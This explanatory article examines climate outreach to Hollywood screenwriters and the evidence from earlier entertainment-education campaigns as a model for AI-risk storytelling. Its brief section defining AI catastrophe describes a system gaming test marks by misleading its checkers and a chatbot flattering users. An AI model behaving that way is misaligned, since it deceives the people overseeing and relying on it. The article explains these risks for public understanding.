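# Climate Outreach to Screenwriters as a Model for AI Risk Storytelling

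## The climate campaign aimed at screenwriters and why AI advocates look at it

Climate storytelling outreach is the organised effort to put climate change into fiction by helping, and sometimes pressing, the people who make it. It took its present form in the United States in 2019 and concentrates on film and television, with offshoots in games, novels and theatre. The organisers publish writing guides, advise on particular scripts, run contests, collect pledges from broadcasters and count how often scripts mention climate change. Their work is a form of an older practice called entertainment-education, which means putting a social or health message into entertainment to change what audiences know, believe or do.

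Some people who fear a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence see the climate campaign aimed at screenwriters as a model. The campaigners started when there was almost no climate fiction on screen, they wrote down much of what they did, and researchers measured the scripts twice. But in 2026 the British magazine Prospect looked back over the pledges, summits and tests and judged their impact still marginal.

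### From a phone call to a second script count

Anna Jane Joyner, who founded the campaign's central organisation, Good Energy, had spent most of her career in communications for environmental campaign groups such as the Sierra Club. According to Nugent (2022), in *Imagine if Hollywood Actually Made Realistic Climate Stories*, two experiences with television changed the direction of her work. In 2014 she appeared in the Showtime documentary series *Years of Living Dangerously*, trying to persuade her father, an evangelical pastor, that climate change is real. In late 2018 Alex Maggio, a writer and producer on the CBS drama *Madam Secretary*, phoned to ask for her help in basing a character on that experience. She founded Good Energy in 2019 as a nonprofit that advises writers.

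Joyner had examples to copy. She told the journalist David Roberts on his podcast Volts that the civil rights group Color of Change had supported Hollywood writers on racial justice for over a decade, and that Define American did similar work on immigration and IllumiNative on Indigenous peoples.

Good Energy began by giving writers free advice. When the pandemic shut down production, the team turned to a written guide, the *Climate Playbook*, and released it in April 2022. According to *Good Energy Launches Groundbreaking Resource to Help Hollywood Accurately Portray Climate Crisis*, the launch statement from Bloomberg Philanthropies, one of its funders, the team consulted over a hundred writers, producers and other creative people, as well as climate scientists and psychologists. Joyner also set a target that half of all scripts refer to climate change by 2030 at the latest, whether in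 a brief moment or a main plot.

A target of that kind needs a baseline, a measurement from before the campaign against which to judge later change. The USC Norman Lear Center's *Glaring Absence* provided one in October 2022. It searched 37,453 television episodes and films from 2016 to 2020 for 36 keywords and found at least one in 2.8% of the scripts. Good Energy paid for the analysis, as the television writer Lynn Elber reported.

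In 2024 Good Energy added a test for individual stories, the Climate Reality Check, developed with Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a scholar of climate novels at Rice University. A story set on Earth in the present or near future passes if climate change exists in it and a character knows it. The check is modeled on the Bechdel test, which a film passes if two women in it talk to each other about something other than a man. Good Energy and the Buck Lab, a research group at Colby College in Maine, applied the check to 250 popular films from the previous decade, and fewer than one in ten passed (*Climate Reality On-Screen*, April 2024).

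The second script count was published on 17 November 2026. It covered 35,120 scripts from 2021 to 2024, according to tvxs.gr's *Κλιματική κρίση / «Πρωταγωνιστεί» σε ταινίες και σειρές αλλά κάτι λείπει* (2026). Marketplace's *Hollywood is talking (slightly) more about climate change* (2026) reports that the share with a climate term had reached 3.2%. By then cinemas were showing *Digger*, with Tom Cruise as an oil magnate, and festivals had premiered *A Statement*, Tom McCarthy's film of the climate history *Losing Earth*. Heatmap News' *There Are Suddenly a Lot of Climate Movies* (2026), by a self-described sceptic, acknowledges that such films had become prominent but questions how many of them were good.

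Good Energy had company throughout:

- The Norman Lear Center, at the University of Southern California (USC), studies entertainment and its effects; it carried out both script counts with Good Energy.
- Hollywood, Health & Society, the center's programme for writers, offers tip sheets, meetings and screenwriting contests, which the Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* describes.
- The Hollywood Climate Summit is a yearly conference, held since 2020, where screenwriters and studio executives meet scientists, activists and funders.
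- albert, an organisation that the British film and television academy BAFTA owns, has worked since 2011 on the environmental footprint of productions and on what they put on screen; twelve British and Irish broadcasters and streamers signed its Climate Content Pledge in November 2021.

### How a script is made, and where an outsider gets in

An American television series usually starts when a writer pitches an idea to a studio, network or streaming service, which may pay for a first script, called the pilot. If the buyer orders a series, a showrunner takes over as head writer and is also responsible for the whole production. The showrunner hires a group of writers, called the writers' room, who spend weeks or months working out what happens over the season and in each episode. Individual writers then draft the episodes, and the showrunner rewrites them. Executives at the studio and network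 send notes, which are requests to change anything from one line to an entire character. The episodes are then shot, and an editor can still cut scenes afterward.

Most films have one writer, or several in succession, instead of a writers' room. Each writes drafts for the producers and the director, and years may pass between the first draft and the shoot.

An outside adviser has no authority at any of these stages and depends on somebody wanting the help. Help is easy to give and accept before the pitch, because the writer has settled nothing yet. Good Energy taught writers at this stage through their union. SEJ's *The Climate Lens* announces a one-hour online workshop for members of the Writers Guild of America East in November 2022. The Hollywood Climate Summit also brought writers together with buyers. *Meet the writers pitching Hollywood studios on climate change stories* (Roth, 2024)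 reports that the Summit received 125 film scripts and television pilots for its second "pitchfest" and, with its advisers, chose 51. The drawback of working this early is that most pitches are never produced.

Once a writers' room is at work, the adviser is helping with a story that already has a buyer. The services in Good Energy's *Explore Climate in Any Story* follow the stages of a script quite closely. They include research briefs, visits to the writers' room, and a document that describes the story's world down to its weather, buildings, clothing and food. Good Energy also reviews finished drafts for accuracy. By then the adviser can correct a detail or suggest a line, but a new plot would mean undoing months of other people's work. Maggio called Joyner at a better time, when he had a character in mind and wanted material.

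Outsiders have little access to the notes stage, yet it governs what writers dare to propose. Maggio told Nugent that after climate change became a partisan subject in the late 1990s, executives and producers worried about alienating audiences, and a generation of writers absorbed the worry. He believed that by 2022 most decision-makers were open to climate pitches, and that writers were now holding back because they did not know where to begin. This is one insider's view, and the choice of remedy depends on whether it is right. A guide and a visit to the writers' room are sensible if writers lack ideas. But if executives still say no, the guide goes to the wrong people, and an agreement with the broadcaster would do more.

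Production schedules also limit how much advisers can influence a story. The Apple TV comedy *Shrinking* films in Altadena and Pasadena, where the Eaton fire killed 19 people in January 2025 and burned several of the show's locations. Its third season takes place in a world without the fire. Climate-Colored Goggles' *'Shrinking' away from the climate crisis* suggests that the writers may have felt they had no time to rework the story, because production began one month after the fire started.

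### What AI catastrophe means

An AI catastrophe is harm that AI systems cause on the scale of a society or of humanity. It could result from misuse, such as people using a capable system to make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. It could also result from loss of human control, when systems act in ways that nobody can correct or stop. The usual explanation for loss of control is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. For example, a system that a company trains by rewarding high test marks may learn to get them by whatever works, including misleading the people who check its answers. A system can do this without hating humans or being conscious. Most misalignment is far from catastrophic, as when a chatbot flatters its users against their interests. The fear concerns much more capable systems with wide access to computers, money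 and infrastructure. Experts disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is, and some think that talking about it draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

People who take the danger of AI seriously want the public to understand it before it arrives, but nobody has experienced it yet, and their arguments tend to be technical. Joyner told Roberts that the climate movement had much the same problem, with plenty of good science and policy conveyed in the language of scientists and policy staff. She wanted to appeal to people's feelings because "you have to feel something before you're willing to do something", as she told Nugent. Fiction can also reach people who would never open a policy paper. In a survey of 2,000 American adults reported in Sustainable Brands' *Impact Entertainment*, 77% said that they learn about social issues from fictional film or television at least occasionally.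 This figure is self-reported and doesn't show what they learned or whether it was true. Unlike climate change, AI is already a familiar subject on screen. In UCLA's *Rewrite this!*, over half of the respondents, who were aged 10 to 24, said that stories about AI leave them fascinated or excited, while 32% said they feel doomed or scared. Advocates therefore want AI stories in which the danger seems real and somebody could do something about it.

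### Six links from advice to policy

Between a conversation with a screenwriter and a safer world lie several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Advice given: a writer reads the guide, attends the workshop or talks to the consultant.
2. Script changed: the finished script contains something that it would otherwise have lacked.
3. Story seen: the film or episode gets made, and people watch it.
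4. Belief changed: viewers come away knowing, believing or feeling something different.
5. Action taken: some of them vote, donate, protest, change jobs or write to a legislator.
6. Policy changed: a government or a company alters what it does.

Success at one link does not show success at the next. A full workshop is evidence that writers were curious, but they may not change their scripts. A script count gives a hit series the same weight as an episode that almost nobody watched, so the share of scripts that mention climate change can rise without reaching a larger audience. People who choose to watch a climate drama may already have cared about the subject. The Norman Lear Center found that viewers of Apple TV's climate series *Extrapolations* felt the show had shaped their knowledge and attitudes, but such self-reports are weaker evidence than a measured change.

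Persuasion is hard to judge even when the audience is one person. Joyner and the documentary crew spent a year trying to persuade her father. Nugent writes that Joyner failed to convince him, but Joyner told Roberts that they moved him "to some degree". She said the evangelical climate advocates made little impression on him, and credited the change to a physicist who had once set out to debunk climate science.

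Belief does not reliably lead to action either. Prospect observes that the European and American publics regard climate change as a serious crisis, but the mass protests of 2019 have not returned.

Losses compound quickly along such a chain. If each of the five steps after the advice succeeded half the time, to use an invented figure, one piece of advice in 32 would change policy. Results in real campaigns vary more than this, because a single film with an enormous audience can outweigh hundreds of passing mentions, and a story may happen to reach the one official who matters. The average piece of advice is therefore a poor guide to a campaign's overall effect, but each link still needs to be checked.

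### Four terms for reading the evidence

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe it directly, so the best substitute is usually a control group of people who are just like the viewers but did not see the film. Researchers create this group by randomly assigning who watches what. If people choose for themselves, the two groups probably differed before the film began.

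In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people watch a climate film, 200 others watch a film about something else, and everyone then rates their worry about climate change from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the climate group 54. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much people's answers usually vary, so researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect size is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. About 58% of the people who saw the climate film would then be more worried than the average member of the control group, compared with 50% if the film had no effect.

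A different sample of 400 people would have given a slightly different gap. A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. In the example, the interval runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the film may have had almost no effect or twice the effect measured. With 800 people in each group, the same four-point gap would have an interval of roughly 2 to 6 points.

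An experiment like this is feasible for a single film but much harder for the whole campaign, because there is no comparable film and television industry without Good Energy to measure against. The share of scripts with a climate term rose from 2.8% to 3.2% between the two counts, but climate was also becoming more prominent in the news during those years. The campaign's effect is the difference between 3.2% and what the share would have been without it, which no one has observed.

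## What earlier campaigns through television drama and soap operas achieved

Campaigners have put messages into popular drama since the 1970s, mostly about health, and climate advocates adopted much of their method. Some of these older campaigns had a control group, which the climate campaign lacks. Their results were often good, although the most quoted figures are not always the best supported.

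### Sabido's telenovelas and learning from models

Miguel Sabido, a writer and producer at the Mexican network Televisa, made seven telenovelas with social aims between 1975 and 1982. The first, *Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me"), is about adults learning to read. LibreTexts' *Las telenovelas* describes its most moving scene, in which an older man in a literacy class reads a letter from his daughter for the first time. The names of literacy centres appeared at the end of the episode, and the next day more than 250,000 people went to ask for information or to enrol. There was no comparison group, so how many would have enrolled anyway is unknown, but it is hard to think of another reason for so many people going that day.

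Sabido built his serials on the psychologist Albert Bandura's work. In Bandura's best-known experiments, children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable "Bobo" doll tended to do the same. Hollywood, Health & Society's *A Conversation*, which brings the two men together, explains that people learned as effectively from watching others on a screen as in real life. In Bandura's theory, people learn a behaviour by seeing what others do and what happens to them as a result. They must notice the behaviour, remember it, be able to carry it out and have a reason to do so. They also need efficacy, the belief that they can do it and that it will make a difference.

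A Sabido serial applies this theory through three kinds of character. Positive models practise the promoted behaviour and do well, while negative models reject it and suffer. Transitional characters begin with doubts or bad habits, change over many episodes, with setbacks, and are eventually rewarded. They matter most because they start roughly where the audience is and show how someone can come to adopt the behaviour. Population Media Center's *Vencer El Miedo* credits the benefits of a recent Mexican telenovela especially to transitional characters, although the center helps make such serials and is not neutral.

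Climate advisers in Hollywood can use only part of Sabido's approach. He was a producer and could plan a whole serial around its lesson, whereas a consultant to an American writers' room can only ask the writers to fit the subject into their own story.

### A Tanzanian radio serial with a comparison region

*Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") was a radio soap opera about family planning and HIV that used Sabido's three character types. Each episode ended with a 30-second epilogue that summed up the issues and encouraged listeners to discuss them. The Communication Initiative's *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning* summarises the evaluation, which Everett Rogers and colleagues published in 1999. Seven stations of Radio Tanzania carried the serial from 1993, while an eighth, in the Dodoma area, broadcast other programmes until 1995. The researchers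 surveyed about 2,750 households a year across both areas and collected records of new contraceptive users from 79 health clinics.

The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data* gives the survey results for the two years in which only one of the areas had the serial:

| Share of respondents | Broadcast area, 1993 | Broadcast area, 1995 | Comparison area, 1993 | Comparison area, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
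| Married women using family planning | 25% | 33% | 51% | 46% |
| Sexually active men using family planning | 14% | 21% | 29% | 19% |
| Married people who discussed it with their spouse | 42% | 51% | 62% | 57% |

Among married women, contraceptive use rose by 8 percentage points in the broadcast area and fell by 5 in the comparison area, Dodoma. The usual calculation subtracts one change from the other, which gives an effect of 13 points. For men it gives 17 points, of which 10 come from the fall in Dodoma. There is no obvious reason why missing a radio serial would lead people to give up contraception, so something else probably caused the declines in Dodoma. Dodoma was also much more urban than the broadcast area and began with about twice the level of use.

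The clinic records are stronger evidence because they do not depend on what people tell an interviewer. New users at clinics in the broadcast area rose from 30 to 45 a month in the first six months, while the number in the comparison area stayed roughly level from mid-1993 to late 1994. After 1995 the Dodoma station, in the comparison area, also carried the serial, and new users increased there as well. Differences between the two areas in 1993 cannot easily explain why new users rose in each when the serial arrived. Tanzania was expanding its family planning services during the same years, so services were available to listeners who went to a clinic.

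Rogers and his colleagues concluded that the serial worked largely by getting people to talk. Of the married women who listened and discussed it with their husbands, 64% adopted family planning, compared with 19% of the others. Part of that gap must exist because couples who can discuss contraception are more likely to use it anyway. The Communication Initiative reports that in 1995, 53% of people in the broadcast area had heard the serial at least once, and 61% of those listened weekly. About one person in three was therefore a regular listener.

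### The trial of MTV Shuga in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young Africans, sex and HIV. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested its third season in urban Nigeria by randomly assigning young people to watch either *Shuga* or a series with no educational purpose. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the Tanzanian comparison. Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were about twice as likely as the control group to have been tested for HIV. The researchers also tested participants for chlamydia, which gave them evidence much harder to dispute than survey answers, and found fewer infections among the women who had seen *Shuga*.

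The season had a subplot about domestic violence. *Entertainment, Education, and Attitudes Toward Domestic Violence* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco, 2019) reports that eight months after the show, men who had watched it were 21% less likely than the control group to justify violence. This is a relative difference, so if 30% of men in the control group justified violence, about 24% of male viewers would. The result also relies on what men told an interviewer, who may have reminded them of the answer the series promoted.

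The World Bank's *Streaming for Social Change at Scale* uses the trial to argue for broadcasting more such drama. Its preliminary estimate is that reaching as little as 1% of the potential young audience in the show's five main markets could have recovered the investment. The estimate assumes that people who come across the series at home, where they can change the channel, respond like people whom researchers invited to a screening.

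### One fact in an episode of *Grey's Anatomy*

The American health research organisation KFF, then called the Kaiser Family Foundation, worked with the writers of the hospital series *Grey's Anatomy* and showed that a drama can teach a fact in a few minutes. According to The Health Care Blog's *You've heard of subliminal advertising, but what about subliminal educating for health?*, KFF and the show's director of medical research wanted a topic that suited the series, that the public understood poorly and that a survey could easily measure. They chose the risk that a pregnant woman with HIV will pass the virus to her baby, which is about 25% without treatment and under 2% with it.

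In the episode, which aired on 1 May 2008, a doctor tells a woman with HIV that with proper treatment she has a 98% chance of having a healthy baby. Holtz Report's *Evidence Based Television* notes that this was a minor storyline with only three brief appearances. KFF's *Television as a Health Educator* (2008) describes three national telephone surveys of regular viewers, conducted one week before the episode, one week after and six weeks after. The share who knew about this chance rose from 15% to 61%, an increase that Benton Institute's *Health Content in Entertainment Television* equates to more than eight million people. By the six-week survey the share had fallen to 45%, erasing about a third of the gain.

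The study had no control group, but the first result hardly needed one, because few Americans had known the fact and nothing else in those two weeks was likely to teach it to millions of them. But KFF had picked a fact that was easy to teach and measure, and the survey offers no evidence that anyone sought an HIV test or treatment because of it.

### The designated driver

The closest precedent for the climate campaign is the Harvard Alcohol Project, because its staff also had to persuade American scriptwriters who had no obligation to help. Jay Winsten of the Harvard School of Public Health began it in 1988 to spread a Scandinavian idea, the designated driver, who stays sober and takes the others home. The staff spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood and met 250 people individually. Grant Tinker, a former chairman of NBC, helped them get meetings. The staff asked for help rather than demanding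 it and let the writers decide what to write. The school, now the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes the project in *Harvard Alcohol Project*.

The designated-driver campaign asked for only a line or two of dialogue. The Harvard Crimson's *Designated Driving Comes to Prime Time* (1988) reported that 13 studios had agreed to include such lines by the launch. Over four years, more than 160 prime-time episodes took up the subject, including episodes of *Cheers*, *Dallas* and *L.A. Law*. The three big networks also ran public service announcements with the same message, in donated airtime worth over $100 million a year by industry estimates.

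Alcohol-related traffic deaths stagnated in the mid-1980s, then fell by 25% between 1988 and 1992, from 23,641 to 17,699. Other traffic deaths fell by only 5% over the same period. If alcohol-related deaths had also fallen by 5%, about 4,800 more people would have died in 1992. Safer cars or better roads cannot easily explain the difference, because they would have reduced both kinds of death.

Factors other than television dialogue could also have contributed, however. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) had been campaigning since 1980 and had won tougher laws, most states had recently raised the drinking age, and police enforcement had increased. In surveys of high school seniors, drinking and driving declined from 1984, four years before the campaign. In a 1987 poll, 91% of Americans already supported the idea of a designated driver and 78% were willing to take a turn at staying sober,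 according to The Harvard Crimson.

The best evidence that behaviour changed comes from roadside surveys, in which researchers stopped drivers on weekend nights and tested their breath. The share with any alcohol in their blood fell from 25.9% in 1986 to 16.9% in 1996. The share who called themselves designated drivers rose from 5% to 24.7%, although about a third of these had drunk something. These changes may not all be due to the campaign, because they were measured over ten years, starting before it began. The case study that Harvard quotes, co-written by one of its own professors, acknowledges that without a control group nobody can say definitively whether the campaign reduced deaths. It seems likely that the campaign helped to make the designated driver a normal part of an evening out, and that this saved some lives. The figures are not enough to determine how many, or whether the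 scripts had more effect than the announcements.

Other advocates followed Winsten to Hollywood. Studio and network heads created the Environmental Media Association, which persuaded writers to show popular characters recycling. According to Harvard's account, the idea then spread "like wildfire", but the account offers no measurements. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention joined the Norman Lear Center to create Hollywood, Health & Society. When a writer brings a question about a story, its staff find a doctor or scientist to answer it, and the writer decides what to use. The program later applied the same approach to climate change. Its advice influenced storylines in almost 900 television episodes between 2009 and 2015, which shows remarkable access to writers but is not yet evidence of an effect on viewers.

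### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

*16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers, began on MTV in 2009. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that it had substantially reduced teenage births in the United States. The first version of their paper put the reduction at 5.7%, or about a third of the overall decline in the 18 months after the series began, according to Brookings' *How MTV's 16 and Pregnant Reduced Teen Births*. *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, the version published in a leading economics journal in 2015, lowered the estimate to 4.3%, or 24% of the decline.

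Kearney and Levine could not randomly assign Americans to watch MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, so they compared places. Areas where MTV was already more popular could be expected to watch more of the series, and they found that teenage births fell faster in those areas once it was on the air. The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that births in both kinds of place would have moved in step without the series. Teenage births were falling quickly everywhere. If they were already falling faster where MTV was popular, the comparison would wrongly attribute to the series a decline that would have happened anyway.

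Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, argued that this had happened. They used placebo tests, which repeat the analysis as if the series had started earlier than it did. These tests should find no effect, because a series cannot affect births before it airs. In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2018), they looked further back and found an "effect" long before the first broadcast.

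In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) replied that their critics had reproduced every result in the original paper and that the disagreement was about whether the parallel trends assumption held. They still considered their evidence strong. But reproducing a result only confirms the arithmetic, and an effect that appears before its cause is a serious problem for the interpretation.

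The two sides also disagree about how the series might have worked. Kearney and Levine found that it led to more tweets and internet searches about birth control and abortion. The critics report in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* that the association disappears or turns negative once the analysis includes periods without new episodes. Rolfes, in *Watching reality TV leads to lower teen birth rates, study finds*, cites another objection from the journalist Jessica Grose, that heavy viewers of such programmes had unrealistic ideas about teenage pregnancy.

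The series may still have prevented some births, but this evidence does not establish that it did. The claim is still repeated publicly. In October 2025, WYPR's *How '16 and Pregnant' contributed to dropping teenage birth rates* (2025) still gave the figure as 5.7%, which the economists themselves had replaced ten years earlier. Funders of story campaigns are likely to see the claim in proposals.

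### Why a story might persuade

Psychologists have several explanations for how stories influence people, and a single drama may involve all of them. One is narrative transportation, or absorption in the story. A viewer who wants to know whether a character survives has little attention left for arguing with the writer. A related one is that a story provokes less resistance because it does not look like an attempt to persuade. People often resist when they feel that somebody is telling them what to do, but they can watch a character make a mistake without feeling instructed. This advantage disappears if the audience notices a lecture, so the advisers' promise to leave the writing to the writers also helps keep the story persuasive.

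Identification means taking on a character's point of view and sharing the character's feelings and aims. The Nigerian trial gives only mixed support to the idea, common among advocates, that identification is the key to the whole process. Banerjee and colleagues found that attitudes to violence improved among people who remembered the characters in the violent subplot, but not among those who identified with the characters. Perhaps viewers only need to remember who did what and how it ended. Efficacy has better support in Tanzania, where the serial made listeners more confident that they could use family planning.

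Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find that stories have a small to moderate effect on average. *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) compared people who had received a story with people who had not. Receiving a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched its message, 0.19 with attitudes, 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, though only a handful of studies measured behaviour. These correlations are equivalent to differences of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations between the two groups. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 health studies and found a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. In that analysis, audio and video stories had an effect but printed ones did not.

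An effect of 0.13 would matter if a drama reached ten million people and the effect lasted. But participants in most of the pooled experiments had agreed to pay attention and were questioned soon afterwards.

### *The Day After*, a warning without an act

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the people in Kansas who initially survive it. About 100 million people watched, according to Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*. The film drew 62% of the households watching television at that hour. No health campaign has had an audience that large in a single evening. But the film did not offer viewers an action comparable to choosing a sober driver. A frightened viewer could join a protest or write to Congress, but neither would obviously prevent a war.

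Many people expected *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. To test this, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Unexpectedly, opinions on nuclear policy barely changed, even though any effect of the film should have been clearest that night.

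In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) thought that the opinion polls had left the wrong impression. They interviewed people at home two weeks before the film and again afterwards, asking how much nuclear war was on their minds and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that the film had made some difference. This is compatible with the poll results, since people can think harder about a danger without changing their minds about what the government should do.

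Any increase in concern does not seem to have lasted. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell finds from survey data that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982. It was already declining when the film appeared, and the film did not reverse the decline.

In a more hopeful account, the viewer who mattered was President Ronald Reagan, who saw the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". But he went on to write, in a passage quoted by Mental Floss, that the United States must do all it can to have a deterrent and to see that there is never a nuclear war. He could have drawn that conclusion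 without changing any policy. The film may have added to doubts he already had, and a survey cannot show what changed one man's mind. Such a result is possible, but campaigners cannot plan for it.

### Conditions that the successes shared

The campaigns that changed behaviour asked for a specific act that an ordinary person could carry out within days: enrol in a class, visit a clinic, take a test or agree on a driver. Winsten's team deliberately asked people to drink in moderation and take turns driving, rather than taking on alcohol abuse as a whole. According to Harvard's account, most of the public already wanted something done about drunk driving, and no economic interest opposed the campaign. Climate advocates do face such opposition, from fossil fuel companies.

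Most of the successes also repeated the message. *Twende na Wakati* ran for years, which gave listeners time to get to know the characters and work out what they would do themselves. The designated driver appeared in different series over four seasons. *Grey's Anatomy* included its message in only one episode, and viewers had begun to forget it six weeks later. The *Shuga* subplot is a partial exception, because it was short and men's attitudes still differed eight months afterwards, but those men had seen it as part of a whole season. A passing reference in one script is enough to be included in a script count, but it gives viewers much less exposure to the message than any of these did.

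Finally, the act a campaign promoted usually depended on an existing service. Sabido's audience had literacy centres to go to, and the Tanzanian listeners had clinics with contraceptives in stock. The designated driver was an exception, since it required only a friend with a car. For most other subjects, somebody has to build and pay for the service before the story goes out, which a scriptwriter cannot do.

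## Counting climate change in scripts and films

Evaluators of the older campaigns could look for a particular act, such as visiting a clinic or not drinking before driving home. Climate advocates want audiences to do many different things, from voting to insulating a house, and no single record would show whether they do them. The advocates have therefore measured an earlier step, whether climate change appears in the story at all, using a computer search for words in tens of thousands of transcripts and a short test that people apply after watching a film.

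### How the 2022 word search worked

In *A Glaring Absence*, Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal (2022) explain the first count in enough detail for a reader to check it. They began with 66 words and phrases that Good Energy and its advisers had recommended. They tested these in the Norman Lear Center's database of transcripts from more than 141,000 films and television episodes, and kept 36. Some of the phrases they dropped, such as "climate anxiety" and "planet is burning", never occurred in the five years they studied.

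The researchers then searched 31,693 television episodes and 5,760 films from 2016 to 2020. They believed these were the vast majority of scripted entertainment shown in the United States in those years, though they could not guarantee that the set was complete. The search included variants of each term, so "fracking" also found "frack" and "fracked".

The search found 1,772 mentions in 1,046 scripts, or about 1.7 per script. Those scripts made up 2.8% of the 37,453 searched, which is the figure campaigners quote. The phrase "climate change" appeared in only 0.6% of scripts. Good Energy's *Research Findings* gives a more precise figure of just under 0.56%, or about 210 scripts in five years.

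The database holds transcripts of finished productions, so the count covers what characters say on screen. It leaves out lines that editors cut and anything the audience only sees, such as a flooded street or solar panels on a roof.

Good Energy sponsored the first count, and a low figure helped its case that Hollywood needed advice. But the count used a long list of words, which raises the figure, so the choice of list did not favour Good Energy. In the second count, a higher figure would help Good Energy, because a rise would reflect well on its four years of campaigning.

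### What the keywords caught

Three terms account for more than half of the mentions:

| Keyword | Mentions | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| climate change | 352 | 20% |
| fracking | 336 | 19% |
| global warming | 273 | 15% |
| save the planet | 134 | 8% |
| carbon dioxide | 129 | 7% |
| sea level | 89 | 5% |
| carbon footprint | 73 | 4% |
| fossil fuel | 57 | 3% |
| the other 28 terms | 329 | 19% |

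Giaccardi and colleagues did not check whether the mentions had anything to do with the climate. They acknowledge that "save the planet" may be unrelated when it appears in a superhero film. "Carbon dioxide" is ambiguous too, since a doctor may be talking about a patient's blood and an astronaut about the air supply. The two terms account for 263 mentions, or about 15% of the total.

At worst, if all 263 mentions were irrelevant and each was the only keyword in its script, the share of scripts with a keyword would fall from 2.8% to 2.1%. The true correction is probably smaller, but a check by hand would have measured it. Eight researchers were already recording the genre, network and audience of each mention, so they could have marked its relevance at the same time.

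The choice of terms affects the result much more than a few false matches do, so two counts are comparable only if they use the same terms. With all 36 keywords the share is 2.8%, and with "climate change" alone it is a fifth of that. The Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* gives a more extreme example from unscripted television, which includes home makeover and food shows. In six months the center found more than 28,000 mentions of climate and sustainability terms, but only 4% of them, roughly 1,100, were "climate change".

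How the researchers classified words also affects a finding that campaigners often repeat, that stories rarely connect climate change with the companies that cause it. Only 12% of climate mentions appeared in a script that also contained a term from a separate list about the coal and oil industries, such as "oil pipeline" or "coal mine". But the climate list included "fossil fuel" and "fracking", a method of extracting oil and gas, and these two terms account for 22% of all climate mentions. If the researchers had put them on the industry list, the connection would have looked less rare.

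The 12% also depends on treating two words in the same episode as linked, even if one comes in the first scene and the other in the last. Giaccardi and colleagues used the same method for extreme weather. They found 4,108 mentions of droughts, floods, hurricanes and similar events, 10% of them in episodes that also had a climate keyword. They warn that the 10% likely overstates how often anyone drew the connection. Figurative phrases such as "a flood of complaints" have the opposite effect, because they count as mentions of extreme weather without a link to climate.

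Two of the report's figures are inconsistent. According to the report, 8% of climate mentions appeared alongside something an individual can do, such as recycling or carpooling, and this happened in 236 scripts. But 236 scripts must contain at least 236 such mentions, which is 13% of the total. The claim that such actions are uncommon in these scripts holds with either figure, but the 8% is unreliable as an exact figure.

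### Who said they wanted climate stories

Campaigners cite a survey in the same report as evidence of demand. It asked 2,003 American adults in November and December 2021 whether they would like to see fictional films and shows with climate themes. 48% answered "some" or "very much", 30% were neutral, and 23% answered "very little" or "not at all".

The survey's respondents did not represent the whole public. Researchers at Yale divide Americans into six groups by their attitude to global warming, from the Alarmed to the Dismissive. The survey used four opening questions to admit only the three most concerned groups, the Alarmed, Concerned and Cautious, who make up about 75% of the population. If nobody in the other quarter wanted climate stories, the share among all adults would be 0.48 × 0.75, or 36%. If the excluded people were as keen as the rest, it would be 48%. Something near the lower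 figure seems more likely, because people who reject the idea of global warming are unlikely to want dramas about it. The frequently quoted figure of 77% who learn about social issues from fiction comes from the same respondents, so it also leaves out a quarter of the population.

Giaccardi and colleagues restricted the survey because they considered these groups the most likely to act and the most receptive to climate stories. That makes sense for an adviser choosing an audience, but a network executive deciding whether a climate plot will drive viewers away needs to hear from the people the survey excluded.

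Saying in a survey that you want climate stories is also easier than watching them. When the researchers asked for an example of a strong or weak climate story, 68% of the replies were some version of "I don't know". The most frequently named title was *The Day After Tomorrow*, then 17 years old, followed by *2012*, a disaster film based on a Mayan prophecy and unrelated to climate change. People who can't remember any climate stories can't easily judge whether they would enjoy more of them. Their answers do support the results of the word search, though, since they suggest that few such stories had made an impression.

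The most useful result for writers may be that 76% of respondents who were hopeful about solving the problem wanted climate stories, compared with 32% of those with little hope. (In the summary, the hopeful are "3.5 times more likely" to want them, but 76 is 2.4 times 32.) Campaigners take this as a reason to write hopeful stories, but the survey cannot show that such stories would attract people with little hope, who may not want to think about the subject in their free time.

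### The second count and the rise to 3.2%

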